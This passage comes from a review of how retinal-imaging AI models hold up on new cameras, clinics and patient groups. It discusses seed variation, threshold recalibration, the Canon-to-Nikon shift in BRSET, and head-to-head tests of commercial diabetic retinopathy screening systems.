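AUROC varied more on the other collections than on the internal test sets for only two of the five designs. This is weak evidence against D'Amour and colleagues' finding, because each seed also changed which images were in the internal test set. With only 73 to 106 images per set, this added noise to the internal figures. Averaging over six pairs of collections also hides some of the external variation. For example, DenseNet121's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.077 when the model was trained on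 ORIGA and tested on RIM-ONE DL.

Specificity varied more on the other collections for all five designs. For EfficientNet-B0 it averaged 0.49, with a range of 0.32 to 0.66 within one standard deviation. A clinic could therefore get very different numbers of false alarms from two identically trained models. The three training runs had almost the same average AUROC, so the main difference was where the operating threshold fell among the new scores. When Rahman and colleagues reset the threshold using 10% of the new images, the standard deviation of specificity dropped from 0.170 to 0.008.

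Some of this variation came from how the original thresholds were chosen. Thirteen of the 15 networks trained on the ACRIMA collection separated its validation images perfectly, so many thresholds were equally good and the choice among them was arbitrary. Resetting the thresholds did not make the models accurate. Across all five designs, mean specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but mean sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609.

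The training seed can also change which method appears better. Sourav and colleagues trained their networks with three seeds, and each method's internal accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.007 across the three seeds. On RFMiD, however, the advantage of the mix over the equal vote ranged from −1.9 to +12.5 percentage points. They acknowledge that the largest gain came from the seed they used for their main external results. On JSIEC, all three seeds gave gains of about 2 points.

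The 95% confidence interval for the average gain on RFMiD, 3.5 to 6.4 points, does not account for this variation because Sourav and colleagues calculated it by resampling the test images while keeping the trained networks fixed. The interval for the sex model's accuracy at Moorfields has the same limitation, and Korot and colleagues reported only an internal score for their second training run.

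*AdvBlur* (2025) reprints diabetic retinopathy results for an earlier method, DRGen. After training on the Messidor-1 collection, DRGen had an accuracy of 44.8 ± 0.9% on the closely related Messidor-2 and 43.1 ± 7.9% on EyePACS. The ± values are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs. After training on Messidor-2 instead, the ± value for EyePACS was only 1.0, so the variation depends on the training data as well as on the new site.

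### Retinal foundation models

A foundation model learns general features from a very large image collection before anyone fine-tunes it for a particular disease. RETFound, a widely used retinal model, learned by filling in hidden parts of retinal photographs. Because every fine-tuning run starts from the same weights, the finished models might behave more alike.

Identically trained models perform similarly on familiar data. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound for glaucoma with three random seeds and got AUROCs of 0.827 to 0.837 on PAPILA and 0.910 to 0.912 on ODIR-5K. But these were internal tests, where even underspecified models should perform similarly.

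Sourav and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RETFound on unfamiliar cameras, but with only one seed. Its accuracy was 0.893 internally and 0.587 on RFMiD, worse than their equal vote of three ordinary networks. Tang found that keeping the foundation model frozen and changing only the classifier on top does not reliably remove camera differences either.

Results from chest X-ray models suggest that how much performance varies between seeds may depend on the foundation model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four such models with three additional seeds. The standard deviation of AUROC was at most 0.001 for two of the models but 0.014 for a third, CheXWorld, which scored 0.616 with the original seed and averaged 0.579 with the new ones. None of these studies measures how much a fine-tuned retinal foundation model's performance varies between seeds on an unfamiliar camera. Measuring this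 would require little more than repeating the RETFound test with ten seeds.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated on shifted data than models trained from scratch, and that size alone did not explain the difference. Their comparison averages over several designs, so it does not show how much two runs of the same design differ.

### A new test for each set of weights

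An external validation result applies to one set of trained weights, not to the program that produced them or the next model it produces. To learn how reliable the program is, researchers have to train several models and report the range of external results. Even that range may understate the uncertainty if only the seed varies, as it did in the work by D'Amour and colleagues, because developers also make fairly arbitrary choices about learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

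This matters for products already in use, because manufacturers retrain them. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) describes updates to medical devices, including a heart ultrasound program whose manufacturer added 30% more training data from three ultrasound devices and two clinical sites. More varied data should usually help, but the retrained model has new weights and may work less well on some camera or group of patients. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, write that developers must validate each modification on a test dataset. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration.

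Collecting a new external set for every update is expensive. The old set can still provide a fair test if nobody has used its results to design or select the new model, which would make the set part of development.

When several models are tested on the same photographs, the best score tends to overstate that model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests ten models on 252 photographs, and each is truly 80% accurate. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the ten would on average score 1.54 standard errors too high, or nearly 84%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller. Picking the top scorer may still be sensible, since some models really are better, but the hospital then has to measure its accuracy on other photographs.

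Feng and colleagues developed statistical methods for reusing a test set a limited number of times. The developer learns only whether each update passed, which limits how much the result can influence the next update. But each result can still lead to a different proposal, so a series of four updates has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible tests. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, splits the 5% error allowance equally among these tests, so each update must reach p < 0.0033. This would reject many real improvements. Feng and colleagues' methods pass the allowance from a successful test on to later ones and account for the similarity between successive models. Their guarantee on the error rate covers only the population that supplied the test images, so it does not extend to a new camera.

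Another approach is to reserve an external set and fix the analysis in advance. Sourav and colleagues had already looked at results on RFMiD and JSIEC while designing their model, so they did not treat either as untouched. For a third collection, REFUGE, they recorded their hypothesis and criterion for success before computing any predictions. The mix then beat the equal vote by 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 5.1 to 9.5) in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The gain was at least 5.8 points with every seed. They had labels for only 800 of the expected 1,200 photographs, but kept the hypothesis and criterion unchanged. If they adjust the model to correct its low specificity on REFUGE, they will need another collection to test the new version.

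## Twelve eye diseases, from a Canon camera to a Nikon

D'Amour and colleagues tested their ten models on one disease, using images from one unfamiliar camera. Tang tested twelve tasks across a single change of camera. Most of Tang's scores barely changed, but a few fell sharply.

The photographs come from BRSET, a public Brazilian collection of 16,266 images of 8,524 patients. Outpatient eye centres in São Paulo took 10,592 of them with a Canon CR-2 and 5,674 with a Nikon NF5050, and one retinal specialist labelled them all (Nakayama, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024). Tang found the Nikon listed second-hand at about R$35,000, against R$95,000 for the Canon, so a model that works badly on Nikon images may do most harm in poorer clinics.

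Tang used RETFound-Green, a small retinal foundation model trained on 75,000 photographs, and kept its weights fixed. The model converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and Tang trained only a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from that list. Sharing one fixed network also removes much of the variation between random seeds. Tang tried five classifiers, including logistic regression, a support vector machine and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and gradient boosting). With four image sizes, from 224 to 952 pixels across, that made 20 combinations per task.

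Tang trained every classifier on Canon images only, then tested it on 2,191 Canon images from other patients and on 5,639 Nikon images. For each task, the table gives the results for the combination that Tang selected on Canon data, with 95% intervals. All figures are AUROCs except those in the last row, which are quadratic weighted kappas between predicted and true severity grades.

| Task | Canon test images | Nikon images |
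|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) | 0.952 (0.928–0.975) | 0.952 (0.931–0.965) |
| Scar from an infection | 0.964 (0.926–0.986) | 0.955 (0.923–0.977) |
| Changes due to severe short sight | 0.991 (0.986–0.994) | 0.975 (0.963–0.984) |
| Enlarged hollow in the optic disc | 0.871 (0.855–0.888) | 0.850 (0.836–0.863) |
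| Naevus (a pigmented spot) | 0.840 (0.729–0.903) | 0.795 (0.711–0.886) |
| Blocked vessel | 0.954 (0.913–0.992) | 0.906 (0.835–0.971) |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 (0.961–0.987) | 0.909 (0.857–0.948) |
| Other diseases | 0.828 (0.784–0.858) | 0.740 (0.708–0.774) |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 (0.809–0.909) | 0.690 (0.635–0.745) |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |
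| Severity of diabetic retinopathy (kappa) | 0.692 (0.615–0.765) | 0.527 (0.478–0.577) |

Seven of the eleven AUROCs changed by less than 0.05. The AUROC for haemorrhage fell by 0.235, to near chance, and the one for hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure) fell by 0.174. A developer who had tested only diabetic retinopathy, as most earlier camera studies did, would have concluded that the change of camera was harmless.

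### How many diseased eyes lie behind the largest falls

BRSET contains only 96 images with the haemorrhage label. Error rates in an earlier study of the same collection, *Deep Learning for Multi-Label Disease Classification of Retinal Images* (Gould, Yang and Clifton, 2024), imply that 72 of them came from the Canon and 24 from the Nikon. Tang's Canon test set held about a fifth of the Canon images, so the 0.804 is based on roughly 15 images with that label.

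Tang describes the Canon and Nikon intervals for haemorrhage as non-overlapping in one caption, but in the table they overlap between 0.670 and 0.716. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. If the two errors are independent and roughly symmetrical, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.06 to 0.41, so some loss is likely, but it could be anything from slight to almost total.

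The method of selection probably also exaggerates the loss for haemorrhage, because in all twelve tasks the combination in the table has the highest Canon test score of the 20. Across all 20 combinations, its average AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.62, a loss of 0.09 instead of the table's 0.235. For hypertensive retinopathy, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.59, as large a loss as in the table, and all 20 combinations scored lower on the Nikon. This finding is much firmer than the one for haemorrhage because it rests on about 97 Nikon images.

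Gould and colleagues trained a whole network on the Canon images instead of using frozen features. On the Nikon images, its F1 was 0.817 for diabetic retinopathy, 0.773 for macular oedema and 0.316 for haemorrhage. A network trained and tested on both cameras scored 0.808, 0.765 and 0.318, so haemorrhage was hard to detect even without a change of camera. The haemorrhage scores come from only 24 and 17 images, but they provide no evidence that the Nikon made the task harder.

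Gould and colleagues also trained a network on Nikon photographs and tested it on Canon photographs, where its F1 was only 0.696 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.650 for macular oedema. They conclude that the Canon-trained network was substantially better, but it was also trained on nearly twice as many photographs, which could explain the difference by itself. Training both networks on the same number of images would have made the comparison fair.

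### Choosing a model by its Canon score

Gradient boosting at 392 pixels had the best score on Canon images for grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy. A support vector machine at the same image size did slightly worse on Canon images but far better on Nikon images. The table gives the kappa on each camera at all four image sizes.

| Classifier (Canon / Nikon) | 224 pixels | 392 pixels | 672 pixels | 952 pixels |
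|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.642 / 0.580 | 0.692 / 0.527 | 0.574 / 0.350 | 0.516 / 0.292 |
| Support vector machine | 0.611 / 0.669 | 0.635 / 0.705 | 0.662 / 0.716 | 0.538 / 0.657 |

At 392 pixels, gradient boosting scored 0.692 on the Canon images and the support vector machine scored 0.635, well within each other's margin of error. On the Nikon images they scored 0.527 and 0.705, which are outside each other's margin of error. Choosing gradient boosting for its higher Canon score would therefore have brought no certain gain on the Canon and a score 0.18 lower on the Nikon. Chance is a poor explanation for the reversal, since gradient boosting scored lower on the Nikon than on the Canon at every image size, while the support vector machine scored higher.

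Both classifiers used the same frozen features, so the Nikon photographs must still have contained the information needed for grading, and the fault lay in how gradient boosting used it. Decision trees repeatedly compare single features with fixed thresholds, such as whether the seventeenth feature is above 0.3. If a camera raises that feature slightly in every photograph, many patients go down the wrong branch. Such a shift can lower kappa, which depends on the exact grade, without lowering the AUROC. For detecting retinopathy rather than grading it, gradient boosting at 392 pixels had an AUROC of 0.926 on the Canon and 0.933 on the Nikon.

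Support vector machines did not always transfer better than other models. For haemorrhage, they scored between 0.56 and 0.59 on the Nikon, while random forests scored between 0.70 and 0.75. For macular oedema, the random forest that Tang selected stayed at 0.952, but a logistic regression rose from 0.927 to 0.990. When several models score nearly the same on the original camera, its images are little help in predicting which will transfer well. A developer could keep all of them and compare them on a small labelled sample from the new camera, as long as other images are set aside for the final test.

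### Why the scores may have fallen

The specialist judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images. Nearly all the difference came from field of view, which was unsatisfactory in 15.8% of Nikon images and 4.8% of Canon images. A photograph failed on field of view if, for example, the optic disc lay too close to the edge or too little of the main vessels was visible. The Nikon images were slightly better for focus.

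Lost information is therefore a natural explanation for a drop, but it probably doesn't fully explain the one for hypertensive retinopathy. Suppose every inadequate Nikon photograph produced a useless score, every adequate one worked as well as a Canon image, and poor images were equally common in diseased and healthy eyes. Both photographs in a random pair would be adequate 66% of the time, so the AUROC would be about 0.66 × 0.864 + 0.34 × 0.5, or 0.74. The actual AUROC was 0.690, and even this extreme assumption gives a value right at the top of its confidence interval. A haemorrhage outside the frame also would not count as missed, because the specialist labelled only what the photograph showed.

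Gould and colleagues trained and tested another network only on images of adequate quality and report a clear improvement, but their tables show little sign of one. F1 for diabetic retinopathy was 0.805, compared with 0.808 for all images, and the AUROC for haemorrhage fell from 0.902 to 0.724. Because BRSET records the quality of each image, Tang could check the effect of quality more directly by scoring the Canon-trained classifiers on only the adequate Nikon images.

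Tang suggests that haemorrhage and hypertensive retinopathy may be more sensitive to a camera's colours and optics. Their signs would then still be visible, but would produce different numbers from those the classifier had learned. However, bleeding is also a sign of diabetic retinopathy, which the classifiers detected equally well on both cameras. If the Nikon's colours disguised blood, the classifiers should have detected diabetic retinopathy less well too, unless they relied on its other signs.

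The classifiers might also have learned a false cue, such as a difference between clinics or export settings within the Canon images. The make of camera could not have been one, because every training image came from a Canon. BRSET's photographs range from 874 to 2,304 pixels in height, so some remain sharper than others after all are shrunk to one size. If one clinic saw most of the patients with hypertensive retinopathy and exported smaller files, sharpness would have predicted the disease in the Canon images but might not have in the Nikon images.

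The patients were probably different too. Judging from Gould and colleagues' error rates, the specialist recorded an enlarged hollow in the optic disc in about 23% of Canon images and 13% of Nikon images, although diabetic retinopathy was about equally common in both. One clinic may have treated more glaucoma, or the specialist may have read optic discs differently in the two cameras' images. The rise to 0.990 for macular oedema also hints at a difference in patients, because worse framing should not make swelling easier to detect. The Nikon cases may have been more advanced.

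Researchers cannot use BRSET to separate the effect of the Nikon camera from the effect of a particular clinic or period. *A Brazilian Multilabel Ophthalmological Dataset (BRSET)* (Nakayama, Goncalves and colleagues, 2026) lists a column for the camera but none for the clinic, and the team removed the examination dates. The paper also defines "haemorrhage" as bleeding with a cause other than diabetes, so a classifier has to flag non-diabetic bleeding but not diabetic bleeding. More diabetic bleeding among the Nikon patients could therefore lower the AUROC even if the classifier recognised blood perfectly on both cameras.

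Training a new classifier on some Nikon patients and testing it on others would narrow down the explanations. If it reached about 0.86 for hypertensive retinopathy, this would show that the Nikon images contain the information needed to detect the disease, and that the Canon-trained classifiers had relied on something that changed. They could have relied on a real sign of the disease that looks different in the Nikon images, or on a false cue that no longer predicts it there.

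In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity when they compared frozen features from several foundation models. On photographs from a Brazilian mobile-phone camera, models trained on eye images had a mean AUROC of 0.592, against 0.754 for models trained on general pictures. The gap was smaller on BRSET's desktop cameras (0.700 against 0.822). This suggests that eye-specific training may suit some cameras better than others, but Restrepo and colleagues warn that the phone dataset also differs in its patients and labels.

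### Several cameras, each with its own patients

Testing on more cameras does not solve this problem if each camera is used on different people. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of VeriSee DR, a Taiwanese screening program, on two series of Topcon cameras and one of Kowa cameras in three general practice clinics. Its developers had trained the program on the American EyePACS collection and on Taiwanese photographs from a Canon. For retinopathy severe enough to need referral, its sensitivity was 89.4% to 95.7% and its specificity 89.3% to 94.2%. In an earlier trial with the Canon, sensitivity was 95.0% and specificity 89.9%.

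Tsai and colleagues found no significant difference between the cameras, but this doesn't show that the program works equally well on all of them. The lowest sensitivity came from about 47 diseased eyes, and its interval runs from 81% to 98%, so a loss of more than ten points is still possible. An ophthalmologist also removed the ungradable images beforehand.

The program did much worse at recognising eyes with no retinopathy at all. Its specificity for that task was between 57% and 74%, mostly because it diagnosed mild disease where the graders saw none. Tsai and colleagues suspect that it mistook tiny camera artefacts for microaneurysms. If they are right, the artefacts had little effect on the referral decision, which depends on more extensive damage. But stricter graders or a different mix of patients could have produced the same false alarms.

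Other papers, including *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, have reported steady results across cameras. The strength of such a finding depends on the number of diseased eyes per camera. In *Validating automated eye disease screening AI algorithm in community and in-hospital scenarios*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2022) invited 166 people at a Beijing hospital event to use any or all of four cameras. The cameras recorded only 10, 3, 10 and 4 images of referable diabetic retinopathy. The AI-100 screening system had an AUROC of 1.000 on the camera with three such images, and the published interval, 0.999 to 1.000, greatly understates the uncertainty.

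Han and colleagues compared AI-100 with an ordinary network trained on the same 52,405 photographs, about a quarter of them from the Canon model used at the event. The ordinary network scored 0.822 on photographs from the Canon and 0.952 on photographs from a Topcon, which supplied at most a small part of its training data. A network should not do worse on the camera that supplied more of its training data, so chance or the choice of participants probably affected these scores more than the camera did.

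Pooling many studies has the same weakness. *From validation to public health impact* cites an analysis of 34 real-world screening studies in which camera type and a country's income level each explained part of the variation in accuracy. Richer countries can buy better cameras, but their patients and clinics also differ in other ways.

### The same eyes on two machines

Photographing each person with both cameras keeps the patients, their diseases and the clinic the same. *Cross-camera Performance of Deep Learning Algorithms to Diagnose Common Ophthalmic Diseases* (He, Bulloch and colleagues, 2023) did this with 504 patients, using a desktop Topcon and a portable Optain camera during a single visit. The researchers removed mismatched and poor photographs, then ran three existing models on the remaining 906 pairs.

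For referable diabetic retinopathy, the model had a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 97.9% on both cameras. Its classifications of the two photographs of an eye agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Kappa was only 0.41 for macular degeneration and 0.32 for glaucoma.

Kappa can be as low as 0.32 even when a model gives the same answer on both cameras for most eyes. Suppose it flags 45 of 900 eyes on each camera, but only 16 eyes are flagged on both. The answers match for 842 eyes, or 94%, and kappa is 0.32. But nearly two-thirds of the eyes flagged on one camera would pass on the other, which is a serious problem for a screening service.

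He and colleagues had ophthalmologists' diagnoses only for diabetic retinopathy, so for glaucoma they could not tell which camera's result was correct. The camera may not account for all the disagreement. Two photographs from the same Topcon would also differ in framing and focus, and a second Topcon photograph of each eye would show how much those differences matter. People also find it hard to judge the optic disc consistently. The review *Portable devices for the diagnosis of glaucoma* reports kappas of 0.54 to 0.64 for observers assessing it on another portable camera, the Volk Pictor.

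Han and colleagues also had a paired dataset of 267 eyes of young employees of the technology company Baidu, photographed on the same day with a Topcon and a Syseye. None of the eyes had any of the three diseases that the models were meant to detect, so every positive result was a false alarm, and the dataset cannot show how often the models miss disease. For macular disease, the ordinary network's specificity was 0.955 on the Topcon and 0.843 on the Syseye, or about 12 and 42 false alarms. Different patients cannot explain that increase. AI-100 had 9 and 11 false alarms on the same photographs, so a better-designed system could use the Syseye images.

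Changing only the camera also fails to reveal some false cues. If the same people were photographed again on another machine, they would still be the same age, so the test would not reveal the age cue that Sharma found in PAPILA. The test would still catch a network that associates one camera's tint with glaucoma, because that network would flag many people on one machine and few on the other.

Changing both the camera and the patients can reveal whether a model relies on cues from either, so passing such a test is stronger evidence, but the cause of a failure is harder to identify. A new clinic could get the stronger evidence and still trace a failure by photographing its patients with both its own camera and the type used for training. Suppose the AUROC was 0.90 in the original internal test, and for the new patients it is 0.84 with the old type of camera and 0.76 with the new one. The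 change of patients and clinic would account for 0.06 of the loss, and the change of camera for 0.08.

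## Screening systems moved to new clinics

Photographing the same patients with two cameras helps to explain why a model's accuracy changes. A health service choosing a product needs to know how many of its own patients the product would miss and how many it would refer unnecessarily. Independent researchers can find this out by running commercial systems on the service's archived photographs.

### Seven systems on veterans' photographs

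*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US veterans with diabetes. Staff in Seattle and Atlanta had taken the photographs between 2006 and 2018. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere. The researchers invited 23 companies and, to encourage them to take part, kept the names of the systems secret.

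No company had used any of these photographs to develop its system. By contrast, a meta-analysis cited by members of the same team in Retina Today found that many retinopathy algorithms used the same datasets for training and for "external" validation. These companies could still adjust their software to the veterans' camera and image format before handing over a locked version.

For each visit, each system recommended referral if it detected any retinopathy or the photographs were unreadable, and no referral otherwise. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7% against the veterans' service's original grades. Errors in those grades may explain part of the shortfall, since a correct answer counts as wrong when the grader made a mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore had eye specialists regrade 735 visits without seeing the original grades.

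On the regraded visits, the service's own graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. System G (80.5% and 81.3%) was the only system not significantly worse than the graders on either measure. Systems E and F found more disease (92.7%) but raised more false alarms. System A had the best specificity, 90.0%, but detected only 74.4% of proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new vessels grow and can bleed or detach the retina. The human graders missed none of the visits with proliferative retinopathy, while the published percentage and p-value imply that System A missed 11 of 43.

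The paper's 95% intervals are too narrow. They match one standard error in each direction instead of 1.96, with the standard error calculated from all 735 visits. Sensitivity depends only on the visits counted as positive, of which there were about 343. The interval for the graders' sensitivity should be about 78% to 86%, not 80.8% to 83.6%, so system G could be several points better or worse than the graders. The finding about system A does not depend on these intervals.

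### How often a positive result is right

Lee and colleagues found that the systems performed better overall in Atlanta than in Seattle. Yet a positive result was right only 25% to 39% of the time in Atlanta, depending on the system, compared with 42% to 63% in Seattle. This share is precision, which doctors usually call the positive predictive value. It depends on both the system and how common the condition is. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people at each of two clinics.

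| | 30% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 300 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Positive results that are right | 270 of 340 (79%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

The system works equally well at both clinics, but someone who compared only the positive predictive values would conclude that it had failed at the second.

Lee and colleagues explain their result this way, stating that 30% of the Seattle population and 15% of the Atlanta population had retinopathy. But their table shows that these percentages include visits with unreadable photographs, which made up 16.2% of visits in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta. Graders recorded retinopathy at similar rates, 13.7% of visits in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta, so Seattle had more patients to refer mainly because it had more unreadable photographs.

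Both hospitals used the same camera, a Topcon TRC-NW8. Atlanta's staff routinely widened patients' pupils with eye drops and retook poor photographs, while Seattle's did not routinely use the drops. Image acquisition can therefore differ greatly between sites that use the same camera. African Americans made up 49% of the patients in Atlanta and 12% in Seattle, and Lee and colleagues suggest that retinal pigmentation may also have affected image quality.

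### Eight systems in an English screening programme

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran a much larger comparison and named the products. Eight of the 25 companies they invited took part, and the systems were tested on 202,886 consecutive screening visits in north-east London. No company had trained its system on images from this programme. The reference was the final grade from up to three human graders. A case was referable if it showed moderate or worse retinopathy, or maculopathy (diabetic damage in the central retina).

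The table gives sensitivity for referable disease, excluding ungradable visits, and the false alarm rate, the share of patients without referable disease whom the system flagged.

| System | Sensitivity, all patients | White / Black / South Asian | False alarms, all patients | White / Black / South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.1 / 98.2 / 98.6 | 69.5% | 70.5 / 69.3 / 68.9 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8 / 98.5 / 98.3 | 39.8% | 35.8 / 48.1 / 39.7 |
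| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 96.4 / 94.2 / 96.1 | 60.1% | 62.4 / 56.7 / 60.3 |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 92.4 / 87.4 / 89.3 | 25.5% | 25.2 / 26.7 / 25.5 |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 91.0 / 83.9 / 86.4 | 44.0% | 54.4 / 37.8 / 38.5 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 87.8 / 85.3 / 87.1 | 19.1% | 17.2 / 21.8 / 19.7 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 82.5 / 84.0 / 84.6 | 13.5% | 10.0 / 16.3 / 15.1 |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 87.6 / 80.3 / 82.8 | 24.6% | 32.5 / 23.6 / 19.4 |

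Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as the programme's first-line graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy, but the conclusion depends on the measure of grader performance. The graders classed 95.4% of moderate-to-severe cases as referable and noticed some retinopathy in 99.4%. The second figure is the fairer standard, because a positive result from one of these systems means only that the software detected some retinopathy or could not assess the image. NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup exceeded 99.4%, and the other five flagged between 96.7% and 98.9% of these cases.

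*Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review for the UK National Screening Committee, rates only the same three systems from this comparison as comparable to human graders in sensitivity for referable disease. Apart from DRISTi, these three also raise the most false alarms. Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that automated systems could cut human grading by 26% to 77%. The reduction would be between 26% and about half for these three, and 77% for MONA, whose sensitivity is just below the 85% that the English programme requires of its human graders.

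Rudnicka and colleagues report no systematic bias by ethnicity. This is well supported for moderate and worse retinopathy, where each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. But for all referable disease, DRISTi and Retmarker were each about seven points less sensitive for Black patients than for White patients.

### A threshold set elsewhere

DRISTi was less sensitive for Black patients than for White patients, but its false-positive rate was also lower for Black patients (37.8% against 54.4%). If its scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier for the sex model, its AUROC would be about 0.82 for Black patients and 0.81 for White patients. It apparently distinguished patients with disease from those without it about equally well in both groups, but gave White patients higher scores overall, so the same threshold flagged a larger share of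 them, whether or not they had disease.

Age may be the reason. DRISTi's false alarm rate rose from 25% among patients aged 30 to 44 to 66% among those aged 75 or over, whose photographs are often blurred by cataracts. If the White patients were older on average, that alone could raise their scores.

A new camera or clinic can shift a model's scores in the same direction, which a new threshold can correct. In *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema from retinal photographs*, Liu, Ali and colleagues (2022) tested a model for detecting swelling of the central retina in Australia, India and Thailand, using a separate threshold for each device. The model had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 80%, compared with 70% and 59% for expert graders. These results apply to the model with its adjusted thresholds, so a clinic with a device that was not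 in the study would need its own labelled photographs to choose a threshold.

### A different mix of disease

Severe retinopathy is easier to detect than mild retinopathy, so a system's sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients screened. In London, Retmarker flagged 79.5% of patients who had mild retinopathy with maculopathy, 96.7% of those with moderate-to-severe retinopathy and 97.7% of those with proliferative retinopathy. The first group made up 76% of referable cases, so overall sensitivity was only 83.7%. If the three groups made up a quarter, a half and a quarter of cases at a hospital clinic, the same detection rates would give a sensitivity of 93%.

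This also makes the veterans' results harder to interpret. Mild retinopathy made up 72% of the disease among them. The veterans' service refers patients with mild retinopathy, but many services refer only those with moderate or worse disease.

A comparison in Tanzania shows how much a product's results can differ between populations. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial systems on 689 people, 379 of whom had referable retinopathy. Three of the companies had also taken part in a London test. In the figures below, ungradable photographs count as referrals.

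| System | London: sensitivity / specificity | Tanzania: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% / 74.5% | 83.9% / 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% / 80.9% | 93.7% / 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% / 86.5% | 89.5% / 76.8% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three systems in London and the lowest in Tanzania. About a quarter of the referable cases in Tanzania were proliferative, compared with one in twelve in London. That difference should have raised every system's sensitivity in Tanzania, but it cannot explain why specificity fell for two systems and rose for the third. The companies may have supplied different versions or thresholds in the two countries, and the photographs and patients also differed. A health service would be unwise to choose between these products based on their ranking in another country.

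### Photographs that nobody could grade

Researchers often remove ungradable images before they calculate accuracy, as Korot and colleagues did at Moorfields. In London, graders judged 5,622 visits ungradable. Including them lowered MONA's sensitivity from 84.2% to 75.2%, but EyeArt's only from 98.2% to 97.8%. These figures imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the ungradable visits and MONA only about 36%. MONA may have been able to grade some photographs that people could not, but confirming that would require examining the patients again.

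In *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2024) tested a Google system, with its thresholds fixed in advance, on photographs of 1,682 eyes of Indigenous Australians. For more-than-mild retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 95.1%, compared with 87.1% and 97.0% for a retina specialist. That analysis left out the 19% of photographs that the system, the specialist or the reference panel had found ungradable, which removed some of the hardest cases, including ones the system itself could not grade. When ungradable photographs counted as referable, the system's sensitivity fell to 93.7% and its specificity to 91.7%, while the specialist's sensitivity fell to 74.4%.

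The second pair of figures is closer to clinical practice, but it depends on unreliable judgements of whether a photograph is gradable. More than half of the system's errors were disagreements over this. Chia and colleagues cite earlier work in which one panel of three specialists identified, on average, only 44% of the images that another panel had called ungradable. Including images called ungradable therefore lowers a system's score partly because experts are inconsistent.

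### Premature infants and a narrower camera

The handling of unusable photographs matters even more in tests of models for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease in which the retinal vessels of very premature babies grow abnormally. Untreated, it can blind a child within weeks. The i-ROP DL model gives each photograph a vessel severity score from 1 to 9. Its developers trained it on images from the RetCam, a camera that captures up to 130 degrees of the retina.

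In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based model for retinopathy of prematurity screening*, Derks, Tekin and colleagues (2025) tested the model in Rotterdam on the Phoenix ICON, a camera with a 100-degree field of view. They used 419 eye examinations of 66 infants, from 213 screening sessions, and kept the RetCam's referral threshold of 2.9. An automatic filter accepted only 1,223 of about 4,400 images, partly because it requires a visible optic disc, which a camera with a narrower field more often leaves out of the frame. The filter rejected every image from 60 examinations (14.3%), and the researchers counted those eyes as referred.

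The published percentages can be reproduced exactly by counting every automatic referral as a correct detection, whether or not the infant had the disease. The counts below are calculated from the published figures and exclude automatic referrals. Only 3 of the 60 eyes had type 1 disease, the form that normally needs treatment. "More-than-mild" disease includes type 1 and some less severe forms.

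| | AUROC | Published sensitivity | Detected from usable images | Published specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, by session | 0.990 | 100% | 17 of 17 | 72.4% |
| Type 1, by eye | 0.977 | 96.5% | 23 of 26 (88%) | 79.3% |
| More-than-mild, by session | 0.886 | 82.0% | 31 of 49 (63%) | 77.0% |
| More-than-mild, by eye | 0.878 | 76.7% | 52 of 86 (60%) | 85.3% |

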